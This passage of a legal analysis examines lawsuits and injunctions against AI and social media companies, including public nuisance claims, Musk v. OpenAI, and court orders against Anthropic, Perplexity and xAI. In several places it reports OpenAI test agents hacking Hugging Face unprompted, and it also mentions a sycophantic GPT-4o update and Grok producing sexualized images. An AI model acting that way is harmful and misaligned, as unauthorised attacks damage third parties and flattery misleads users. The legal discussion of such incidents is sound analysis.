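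Florida rejected the settlement, and Uthmeier called the payments "peanuts". New Mexico was outside the deal because it had already won its own trial, according to WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share*, although a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times said that it had rejected the settlement too. In October Uthmeier asked a court for a temporary injunction requiring Meta to protect children better.

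The settlement ended a recently begun federal trial in Oakland over claims that Meta had designed its apps to addict children and had misled users. There was no verdict, so the settlement resolved nothing about nuisance law. It did get the states something that Biedscheid thought he could not order. Meta agreed to turn autoplay off by default for teenagers, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit*. It also accepted a two-hour daily limit, which parents can remove. The payment that depends on rivals partly addresses the problem of regulating a single company. Because a company can consent to terms that a judge could not impose, a settlement with an AI developer could also go further than any likely judgment.

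### Scholars for and against

Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School, a leading critic, argued in a 2011 article that public nuisance is not really a tort, meaning a private wrong for which the victim can sue. It began as an offense against the public that officials prosecuted, and he thinks it should protect only interests that everyone shares, such as clean air or an open road. In a 2023 essay, *The New Public Nuisance*, he called the modern product cases "illegitimate and dysfunctional". When a judge decides that selling something was a nuisance, the company learns the rule only after it has acted, so he would leave it to legislatures to say which activities are nuisances. He also objects to governments hiring private lawyers for a share of the winnings, because it gives those lawyers a reason to prefer large payments to good policy. Private plaintiffs' firms represent the state in both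 New Mexico's case against Meta and Florida's case against OpenAI.

Leslie Kendrick of the University of Virginia takes the critics' objections seriously but does not think they defeat the doctrine. Public nuisance has always been broad and changeable, so she doubts that history can confine it to land and waterways. She is more concerned about whether courts are the right institution, but she argues that these suits tend to arise after other forms of regulation have failed, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect lawsuit may be no response at all. The American Law Institute's position is closer to Merrill's. In a 2020 volume on claims for economic loss, it noted that most appeals courts had rejected nuisance claims over products, and it advised leaving such harms to product liability law.

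Merrill is right that the opioid companies could not have known which states would hold them liable, but his objection is weaker against an injunction. If a judge orders OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats minors starting next month, OpenAI does not have to pay for having guessed the law wrongly, and it can ask the legislature to reverse the rule, as gun makers did in Florida. Kendrick's argument is strongest where there is no regulator, as with frontier models. But regulatory failure is only a reason for somebody to act, and a judge must still find that the company's conduct meets the legal definition of a nuisance.

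### A right common to the public

The Florida Attorney General defines a public nuisance in his complaint as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". He alleges that ChatGPT has damaged public health, safety and peace and imposed severe costs on the state. OpenAI can use the Rhode Island court's reasoning to reply that every suicide or addiction happened to a particular person, whose family can sue.

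Florida's best response is to follow New Mexico and show what the harms cost schools, hospitals and police. But this approach has no obvious limit. Alcohol, cars and sugary drinks also put people in hospital, so if public expense were enough, every popular and harmful product would interfere with a public right. Some of Florida's allegations fit the older cases better. A shooting at a public university endangers everyone on the campus. The 1940 case about unskilled medicine is also a fair comparison for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to anyone who asks, although, as a New Mexico precedent, it is only persuasive authority in Florida.

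The statutes that Florida cites pose a further difficulty. Section 60.05 lets the attorney general sue over nuisances defined in another section, which concerns a "building, booth, tent or place". OpenAI will argue that a chatbot is none of these. Florida can fall back on the common law and on section 823.01, a criminal provision that covers anything that tends to annoy the community or injure the health of citizens in general.

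For models not yet released, interference with a public right is easy to show when the feared harm is a catastrophe, because an attack on a power grid or a loss of control over a model would endanger the general public. It is harder to show for break-ins. Hacking Hugging Face harmed one company and perhaps its users, while breaking into a government health database or sending police a false report comes closer to interfering with public services.

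### Control when the harm is done

AI developers probably differ most from the companies that won earlier cases in how much control they keep over their products. A paint company could not go into a house decades later and remove its paint, and Johnson & Johnson could not take a pill back from a patient. ChatGPT generates every answer on computers that OpenAI owns or rents, so OpenAI can change the model, add a filter, suspend a user or switch the service off. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update made the model flatter users excessively. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter in June 2026.

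An AI developer is more like a pharmacy than a pill maker. Walgreens handled each prescription and could have refused the suspicious ones. A developer's systems process each request, and the developer can program them to refuse. The developer has more control than a pharmacy in one way, because its product keeps changing after the customer starts using it. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT by default learns from users' conversations, that it has remembered details about them since 2024, and that Sam Altman personally decides which features to approve.

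His complaint is not entirely consistent on this point. He says in one paragraph that the defendants "operate" and "control" ChatGPT, but in his design defect claim he says that it is defective when it "leaves Defendants' control", the usual language for packaged goods. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, so this does not defeat the case, but OpenAI will quote the second passage when it disputes the first.

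Florida precedent also weighs against these claims. In 1999 Miami-Dade County sued gun makers over their designs and sales methods. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because a defendant must control the activity that creates the nuisance. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001) and called the county's request for safer designs an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida trial judges must generally follow that decision unless their own district's appeals court disagrees.

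The outcome may depend on whether a judge describes the activity as the shooting at Florida State University or as ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of it. OpenAI had no more control over the shooting than a gun maker would have, but it completely controlled ChatGPT's side of the conversations. The second description fits the complaint better, because Florida is suing over ChatGPT's behavior. But the appeals court's other objection, that the state is asking a judge to regulate an industry, would still stand.

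The argument from control does not apply to every model. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025. Once people have copies, the developer has little control over them, much like the paint company after it sold its paint.

A developer also has complete control of a model that it has trained but not released, so a judge could abate a nuisance simply by ordering the company to keep the model where it is. But a model that stays on the company's own computers ordinarily harms nobody, which leaves nothing to abate. The July attack on Hugging Face is the exception. OpenAI's agents were still being tested, and they did damage because the company's control had failed. Plaintiffs can cite that attack to argue that legal control, meaning the right and the ability to shut a system down, should be enough even when practical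 control lapses for a few days.

### Causation through users

In every product case, the harm passes through somebody else. Doctors prescribed the opioids, and Facebook's harms came partly from other users, including sexual predators. Courts have long accepted some claims of this kind. New Mexico's supreme court once considered whether a dance hall was a nuisance because its patrons brought litter, smells and noise to the area. Biedscheid wrote that Meta, like a business with physical premises, could be liable for repeated breaches of the law that resulted from its operations.

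He was particularly impatient with Meta's defense of its chatbots. Meta had told him how hard teenagers worked to evade its age checks, yet it expressed surprise that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He wrote that it was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse the chatbots. Plaintiffs will probably quote that passage against AI developers, because OpenAI also says that users who come to harm have often evaded its safeguards or ignored its terms.

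Florida's causal evidence is strong in some individual cases but so far weaker for the whole state. Prosecutors have the accused gunman's ChatGPT conversations, which could show what the chatbot told him. But he made his own decision to shoot, and courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. To prove a statewide nuisance, Florida would also want something like Ward's analysis, an estimate of how many people would not have harmed themselves or others without ChatGPT. Ward had years of surveys that asked about social media, but ChatGPT has been available only since late 2022, and the people who confide in it may already have been in trouble.

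The causal chain is shorter when agents act by themselves. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so no third party, such as a doctor, predator or gunman, shares the blame. On causation, the nonprofits' hacking claim is therefore stronger than any of the opioid claims. For a future catastrophe, the difficulty is showing that the harm is likely enough. Biedscheid applied New Mexico's rule that a court may act on a threatened harm only if it is "highly probable", the same phrase the majority used in the *Wilsonville* landfill case. He could find that more notifications would probably mean less sleep because Meta had already tested this on a large number of teenagers. No such evidence exists for a model more capable than any yet built.

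### Unreasonable conduct

A factory owner does not commit a nuisance merely by leaving somebody worse off; the interference must also be unreasonable. Biedscheid cited the jury's finding of 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's interference was unreasonable, and said the state had also proved this in other ways. He accepted that Meta's platforms had real value for families, small businesses and isolated people, so he tried not to make them uncompetitive.

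The Florida Attorney General similarly bases his nuisance count on the conduct alleged in his nine other counts. If he proves deception, he has a good start on proving unreasonableness. Proving nuisance would also give the court a basis, which the deception claim does not, for ordering OpenAI to pay to undo harm across the state. Florida's motion for a temporary injunction is harder to decide on this theory because the judge would have to predict a jury's verdict, whereas Biedscheid already had one when he turned to nuisance.

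The executives' warnings are more useful for proving knowledge than for showing how soon a catastrophe might happen. In California, the *ConAgra* court based liability on what the paint companies knew when they promoted their product. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". Altman and Amodei can hardly claim they were unaware of the danger, so a plaintiff who proved an interference would have little trouble proving knowledge. The nonprofits are suing in California, where trial judges must follow *ConAgra*. They would still have to identify something comparable to promoting lead paint for nurseries, such as releasing tool-using agents that the company knew it could not contain.

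Opioid sellers could point out that federal agencies had approved their drugs and licensed their businesses. Developers of frontier models have no equivalent approval to cite, but they also have broken no licensing rule, because none exists. A judge would have to weigh a new model's benefits against its dangers with little guidance from legislators, and Merrill thinks judges should not have that task.

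In the June complaint, Uthmeier asks the court to declare that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. That list doesn't include developing new models, so unless he amends the complaint, this count gives little support for halting their development.

The factory comparison that helped New Mexico win would also be an obstacle for plaintiffs who want a halt. Biedscheid could order Meta to clean up because he thought the platform could be separated from its harmful effects, and he promised not to shut it down. The nonprofits say that more capable AI is itself the danger, so on their account there is no safer version for a court to order. Courts have occasionally closed a site completely, as in *Wilsonville*, but the company in that case could take its waste to another site.

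## Whether judgment after trial comes too late: Musk v. OpenAI

Plaintiffs who want an order before trial usually argue that a later judgment could not undo the harm. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tests that argument on a change in the company's legal form. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change. OpenAI completed a version of it that October, and the trial came the following spring.

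### OpenAI's structure and the planned conversion

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its charitable purpose. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. Microsoft became a major investor. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that sells shares but must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have received shares and lost control. Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction on 29 November 2024, when the conversion was still a prospect.

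### The four orders Musk sought

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the federal social media cases, refused the injunction in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 4 March. Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI employee, had asked her to stop the defendants from:

1. making or enforcing agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors
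2. sharing board members with Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information obtained that way
3. converting the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets
4. having OpenAI do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest

Each request also covered any action "tending to have the effect" of the forbidden one. At a hearing in February, the judge had criticized the filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). For example, the requested ban on doing business, read literally, would have stopped the nonprofit from dealing with its own for-profit arm, because Microsoft, a defendant, held a large stake in that arm.

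The request about investors failed mainly for lack of evidence. Musk and xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could not bring this claim because any injury was xAI's. xAI relied mostly on three newspaper articles, which the judge could consider at this stage but gave little weight. It admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had told certain investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in a rival. The judge also found no irreparable harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

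That part of the ruling should worry the plaintiffs in the 2026 suits, who rely heavily on press reports of what AI agents did. But they have better evidence available than xAI had, because OpenAI has published its own account of the Hugging Face attack.

The request about shared board members failed because the overlap had ended before Musk added this claim to his complaint in November 2024. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, left OpenAI's in March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, gave up her seat as a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Musk cited the rule that a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the rule can prevent a valid case from being dismissed, but does not give a plaintiff standing to sue over conduct that had already ended. There was no evidence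 that the overlap would resume, so she dismissed the claim.

The same distinction could matter to developers that pause risky work. OpenAI announced its broad pause in September 2026, after Florida sued but before the nonprofits did. In federal court, the nonprofits would have to show that OpenAI was likely to resume. That would be easier than it was for Musk, because OpenAI said it intended to resume once it had better safeguards.

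The request about self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a nonprofit's directors have a financial interest, failed because the plaintiffs were not entitled to bring it. California lets only the attorney general, the nonprofit, one of its members, directors or officers, or a "relator" (a private person authorized by the attorney general) sue over such transactions. Musk and Zilis had asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status and had not heard back. They had also named him as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to make him a plaintiff. He turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

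### The charitable trust "toss-up"

The request to stop the conversion came closest to succeeding. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. A recipient who accepts property given for a charitable purpose has a legal duty to use it for that purpose, but a donor who gave without conditions cannot complain later about how the recipient used the gift. Nobody disputed that Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million, although reports of the trial usually put the figure at $38 million.

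No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk relied mostly on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for a preliminary injunction, and she called Musk's chance of winning on this point a "toss-up".

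Musk did better on the rest of the test. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach would serve the public interest and the balance of equities would "certainly" favor Musk. She saw nothing unfair in keeping OpenAI's corporate form as it was, as long as the case moved quickly. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause "significant and irreparable harm".

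At the February hearing the judge had sounded much more skeptical, calling it a "stretch" for Musk to claim that he would be irreparably harmed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). The two remarks are about different victims, the public and Musk. Musk, a billionaire with his own AI company, would struggle to show that money could not compensate him. But the public had subsidized OpenAI through tax deductions for its donors, and no damages award to Musk would repay the public. Musk's lawyers had first described the harm as an unfair advantage over competitors. When the judge restated it at the hearing as a misuse of tax-deductible donations, they agreed.

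A federal judge was willing to count harm to the public as irreparable harm, which helps plaintiffs in AI cases who fear a harm to everyone. But her statement was conditional and did not affect the result, and under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter*, the plaintiff itself must be likely to suffer irreparable harm.

The judge set out the Ninth Circuit's softer test earlier in the order but did not explain why a toss-up failed it. A claim that might well succeed seems to raise the "serious questions" the test requires. At a 50 percent chance of winning, Posner's formula also depends only on which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and she had already said that a short freeze would not be unfair to OpenAI. One possible reason is Musk's offer, three weeks before the ruling, to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion. She noted that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable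 harm, which the softer test still requires.

On standing, the judge let Musk proceed with this claim even though he had no position at OpenAI. Under the older view in trust law, someone who gives property to a charitable trust normally cannot sue to enforce it, but she followed the newer view that a donor can. This helps few people who are worried about AI, since very few of them have founded and funded one of the companies.

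She then offered Musk an early trial, in the fall of 2025, on the conversion, because the public had an interest in the outcome and an unlawful conversion could do harm. The full case, with its 26 claims, would probably not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. The offer did not require OpenAI to delay the conversion until the early trial.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general protect charitable assets because a charity has no shareholders to do it. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because it is based there. Both were already reviewing the restructuring when Musk asked for his injunction.

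On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had done so after talking to civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. In September it announced a revised transaction. Both attorneys general allowed it to proceed, and it closed on 28 October. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published her conditions the same day. Under them, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

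It was less clear how independent the nonprofit would be. The two boards initially had almost the same members, and Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board. Steven Molo, Musk's trial lawyer, compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported.

In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) said the attorneys general had reviewed the deal for more than a year and that negotiating with them had changed its structure. OpenAI had reason to stress official approval while defending the deal, but the published conditions support its account. The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, whereas the October 2025 transaction kept it.

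Musk did not ask the judge to stop the revised transaction when he learned of its terms in September, or at any later point before it closed. His earlier motion had argued that OpenAI lacked the attorneys general's approval, so a second motion would have needed a different argument.

### The trial and the time limit

The trial did not take place in the fall of 2025. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the charitable trust claim (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*), having already scheduled the trial for the spring. It began in late April, almost 14 months after she refused the injunction and six months after the restructuring closed. She split it into a liability phase and a remedies phase, with a jury that would only advise her (Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026)).

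On 18 May, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. The Free Press Journal reported time limits of three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit. Each period normally starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the wrong. Musk sued in August 2024, so his claims were on time only if the periods started no earlier than August 2021 for breach of trust and August 2022 for unjust enrichment.

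Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found the claims were filed too late, so they never decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. Some reports nevertheless said the jury had rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed its founding principles. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but time limits exist partly so that people do not have to build a business for years under the threat of an old complaint.

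The day after the verdict, Musk asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the two claims. He needed one to appeal at once because the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided. By 10 August 2026, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. The March 2027 trial in Texas that it announced concerns a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies.

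An appeal would be difficult because when Musk became aware of the alleged wrong is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

### Unwinding the restructuring

Musk did ask the judge to undo the restructuring, but only three weeks before trial. In January 2026 he had sought more than $100 billion for himself from OpenAI's nonprofit. On 7 April, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he gave up any personal gain and asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, return their gains and Microsoft's to the charity, hold OpenAI to its founding commitments and, "most fundamentally", unwind the conversion.

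OpenAI objected that Musk had never pleaded this and had no evidence to support it. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in May 2025 that he lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and OpenAI argued that he was doing so again by asking for money to go to the nonprofit. A claim for his own benefit made Musk look like a rival seeking a payout, but a claim for the charity's benefit arguably belonged to someone else. *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 17 April, the judge doubted she had the authority to grant the relief he wanted. She never had to decide, because the verdict made the remedies phase on these claims unnecessary.

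Whether the judge could have undone OpenAI's conversion is a separate question from whether Musk was entitled to that remedy. Courts sometimes reverse corporate deals long after they close. Musk cited *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a door maker to sell a factory it had acquired in a merger, although the plaintiff had sued four years after the merger closed. OpenAI's investors and employees, however, held shares in a single business that Musk's side valued at about $800 billion, and OpenAI had spent much of the investors' money on computers and salaries. A judge could rewrite the charter and cancel the shares but could not recover money already spent, and would have to decide what the shareholders were owed.

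Courts can reverse a restructuring, but doing so gets harder as more people rely on it. This is a good reason for a short freeze before closing, when a mistaken order would cause only some delay. The argument is weaker for a long freeze because investors can withdraw during it.

The acts at issue in the 2026 suits vary much more in how reversible they are. A developer that trains a model and keeps it on its own computers can delete it later. A developer that offers the model through its own service can withdraw it, although nobody can undo what users did with it in the meantime. But a court cannot get back every copy of published weights or reverse a death. The argument that judgment will come too late therefore best supports orders against publishing the weights of a dangerous model or giving poorly contained agents access to the open internet. It is weaker for training alone, unless the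 danger can arise during training. The Hugging Face attack, by agents that OpenAI was still testing, suggests that it can.

Delay can also do irreversible harm to a developer. xAI made a similar argument against OpenAI, saying that early leaders in AI gain advantages that rivals cannot later overcome. Its evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had a two-year lead. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found this insufficient given how much money xAI had raised. A developer fighting a halt would need stronger evidence, such as testimony from customers or investors that they would leave.

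### Did the court act too late?

On one reading, the case shows that courts cannot act in time. The judge thought a wrongful conversion would cause irreparable harm but let it go ahead because she could not tell from the early record who would win. The deal had closed by the time of the trial. Syracuse law professor Shubha Ghosh doubted that the courts would ever reach the substantive questions, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

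That reading blames the court too much. The version of the conversion that Musk first attacked never closed. He did not seek an early order against the version that did, and he asked to undo it only on the eve of trial. The jury also found that he had sued too late. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. Musk sought an emergency order against the last step in a process that had begun years before, and by then it was too late to challenge the earlier steps.

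Others thought the early ruling had helped Musk. The local news site Piedmont Exedra described it that way in *Injunction malfunction* (2025), and Fortune (2025) thought the judge was inclined to block the conversion if she found that a trust existed. On this account, her order, the prospect of a trial and the attorneys general together pushed OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI changed its plan two months after the order. But the evidence that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI is much stronger than the evidence that the judge did. OpenAI named their offices when it announced the change, and Delaware's conditions match what changed. Its silence about the lawsuit doesn't prove the suit had no effect, because the company was unlikely to credit a man who was suing it.

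The attorneys general were probably decisive. They had time, access to OpenAI's plans and no problem with standing, and OpenAI badly needed their consent. The judge had to work from two parties' disagreement about a handful of old emails. Her ruling may have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore the officials, since closing without their approval would have given Musk a better case for an injunction.

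The case therefore does not prove that a plaintiff needs an early order to prevent harm. The attorneys general could withhold consent to OpenAI's restructuring, and they got a large part of what Musk had wanted without any injunction. But they had that power only because OpenAI's founders chose in 2015 to make it a charity. No official has a similar veto over the training of a new model.

### Safety was not on trial

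Musk's claims were about charity, contract, fraud and competition, so the judge did not have to decide whether a model was dangerous. She heard the motion in early 2025, long before the break-ins of 2026, and her finding about irreparable harm concerned the misuse of donations. The verdict is not evidence that OpenAI's work is safe, or that a court would refuse to halt a dangerous model.

Safety entered the case only through OpenAI's mission. Musk wanted an order requiring "safety-first AI development", with the court continuing to supervise future product releases. But the passages that Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the founding documents are about benefiting the public and do not mention safety. The documents also state that OpenAI will seek to "open source" its technology when applicable. An order enforcing that text might have pushed OpenAI toward publishing its models, which could not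 be undone.

The restructuring's direct protections for safety came from the attorneys general. Those protections did not prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later. The safety committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the agents that carried out the attack.

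## What a court can order and enforce

Musk wanted a judge to order "safety-first AI development" and to supervise OpenAI's releases afterward. The judge would have had to decide what "safety-first" required every time the two sides disagreed. A judge can punish disobedience only if the order specified what the defendant had to do, so the wording matters as much as the size of the danger. Most orders that plaintiffs have sought against AI companies are much narrower than a halt to development, such as an order to stop a chatbot from printing song lyrics.

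### Song lyrics and shopping agents

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued because Anthropic had trained its chatbot, Claude, on their lyrics and Claude sometimes reproduced them. Anthropic agreed to one of the two early orders the publishers wanted, and Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for Northern California approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic had to keep its existing filters that stopped Claude from printing lyrics, apply similar ones to new models, and investigate failures that the publishers reported. It could redesign the filters if they stayed about as effective.

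The second order would have stopped Anthropic from training new models on the publishers' lyrics. Lee refused it on 25 March 2025. The publishers said that unlicensed training was destroying the market for licenses, but she wasn't persuaded that they were suffering a loss that money could not repair. She also doubted that anyone could manage or enforce the order, because it would have covered the publishers' huge and growing catalogs, not just the 500 songs in their complaint. She left open whether training on lyrics was legal. The publishers could not have checked from outside whether Anthropic was obeying a training order, but they could check the output order they did get by asking Claude for a song.

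Amazon initially did better against Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart.

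On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found irreparable harm and wrote that Perplexity had "made clear" that it would continue without an injunction, Search Engine Journal reported. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems or create accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data it had obtained and certify its compliance (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*).

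The Ninth Circuit suspended the order against Perplexity on 16 March, a day before it would have taken effect, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). On 4 August it set the order aside, holding that when a customer gives the agent a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). Retail Insight Network reported that the judges also thought the other parts of the test favored Perplexity and that the order would hold back an emerging technology. Amazon's lawsuit continues.

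The ruling complicates the strongest claim in the San Francisco suit, which concerns agents that hack. The developers can now argue that a company does not "access" a computer just because its software does. But the Ninth Circuit case involved an assistant that, according to Ropes & Gray, cannot operate without a user's direction. No customer sent OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were working on a test OpenAI had set, so OpenAI is the closest thing to a user in that case. A federal court's reading of a California statute also doesn't bind the San Francisco court.

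### The Dutch order against Grok

An Amsterdam court issued the clearest order against an AI feature. In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit posted photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI added restrictions in January, but Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online abuse, thought they were not enough. It asked the court for an early order on 19 February 2026, and the court granted one five weeks later.

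A judge may need little proof when the question is narrow, as the judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026) shows. xAI's lawyers had categorically denied that Grok could still make sexual images of real people without their consent. Within days, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a man and got a video of him undressing, without Grok asking whether he had agreed. The lawyers had also said that no safeguard could be 100 percent effective, which was inconsistent with their denial. xAI had never tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because making such images is a crime. The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked and held that this was enough to make the case urgent.

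xAI argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool, much like the argument that later won Perplexity its appeal. The Dutch judge answered that xAI was the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controls what Grok can do, whether or not it was also liable for them. The two rulings applied different laws, but they show that much depends on whether a judge asks who committed the act or who can stop it.

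The order bars xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also bars xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the ban on undressing. xAI and two X companies each had to confirm in writing how they had complied, or pay €100,000 a day up to €10 million. They would reach the cap after 100 days, and €10 million is a modest sum for companies of their size.

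The wording specifies a result and lets xAI decide how to achieve it. One forbidden image is enough to prove a violation, but the wording may demand something that xAI says no developer can do. Under the lyrics agreement, by contrast, Anthropic could keep its filters exactly as promised and still let some lyrics through. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, asked the High Court in London for a different kind of order, one compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

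It is unclear whether xAI complied with the Dutch order. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, wrote on the day of the judgment that the companies had ten working days to report. A later summary by Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, mentions neither a report nor a penalty. The court at least acted faster than the European Commission, which had opened its investigation of Grok in January. In December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for meaningful enforcement.

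### Orders against a release or a training run

An order against releasing a model would be larger than any of these but still fairly easy to police. A release is public, so the plaintiff would see a breach, and the company could comply by leaving the model on its own computers. An order against training would be harder to enforce because nobody outside a company can easily see a training run. It would need inspections, and it would have to distinguish a forbidden run from ordinary research, which uses the same computers and staff.

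In *Waymo v. Uber* (2017), Waymo accused a former engineer of taking thousands of confidential files to Uber, which was building its own self-driving cars. Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files, keep the engineer away from work on lidar (the laser sensors at issue), and let Waymo's lawyers inspect that work, but he did not stop Uber's self-driving program. A similar order against OpenAI might let an outside expert read the logs of AI agents being tested while research continued.

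### Wording that supports contempt

A judge enforces an injunction through contempt, which usually means fines that grow until the defendant obeys, and in extreme cases jail. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and federal rules are similar. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts generally should not hold someone in civil contempt when there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct.

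The eight states' condition that self-improving models be "aligned with human values" would almost certainly fail this test. People disagree about values, and researchers disagree about how to measure a model's alignment with them. OpenAI could avoid contempt by running its own tests and reporting that a model had passed, because a state expert's disagreement would only show that there was room for doubt.

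A judge could rewrite the condition to depend on facts that both sides can check. SB 53, California's law on large developers, defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. An order could forbid OpenAI from letting an AI agent start a training run above that threshold without a named employee's written approval. Both sides could then check the computing records and the signature. This order would be much weaker, though, because an employee could approve a dangerous run, and a smaller run may be dangerous too.

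Florida's condition, "independent third-party guardrails and approval", is better because a judge can at least find out whether somebody approved. The order would still have to name the reviewer and the tests. METR and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are plausible reviewers because both have examined frontier developers' systems. But a Florida judge can't easily force a federal agency to do the review, and METR could decline. The reviewer would also have to certify that a model is safe to *develop* before it exists, and there is no accepted test for that.

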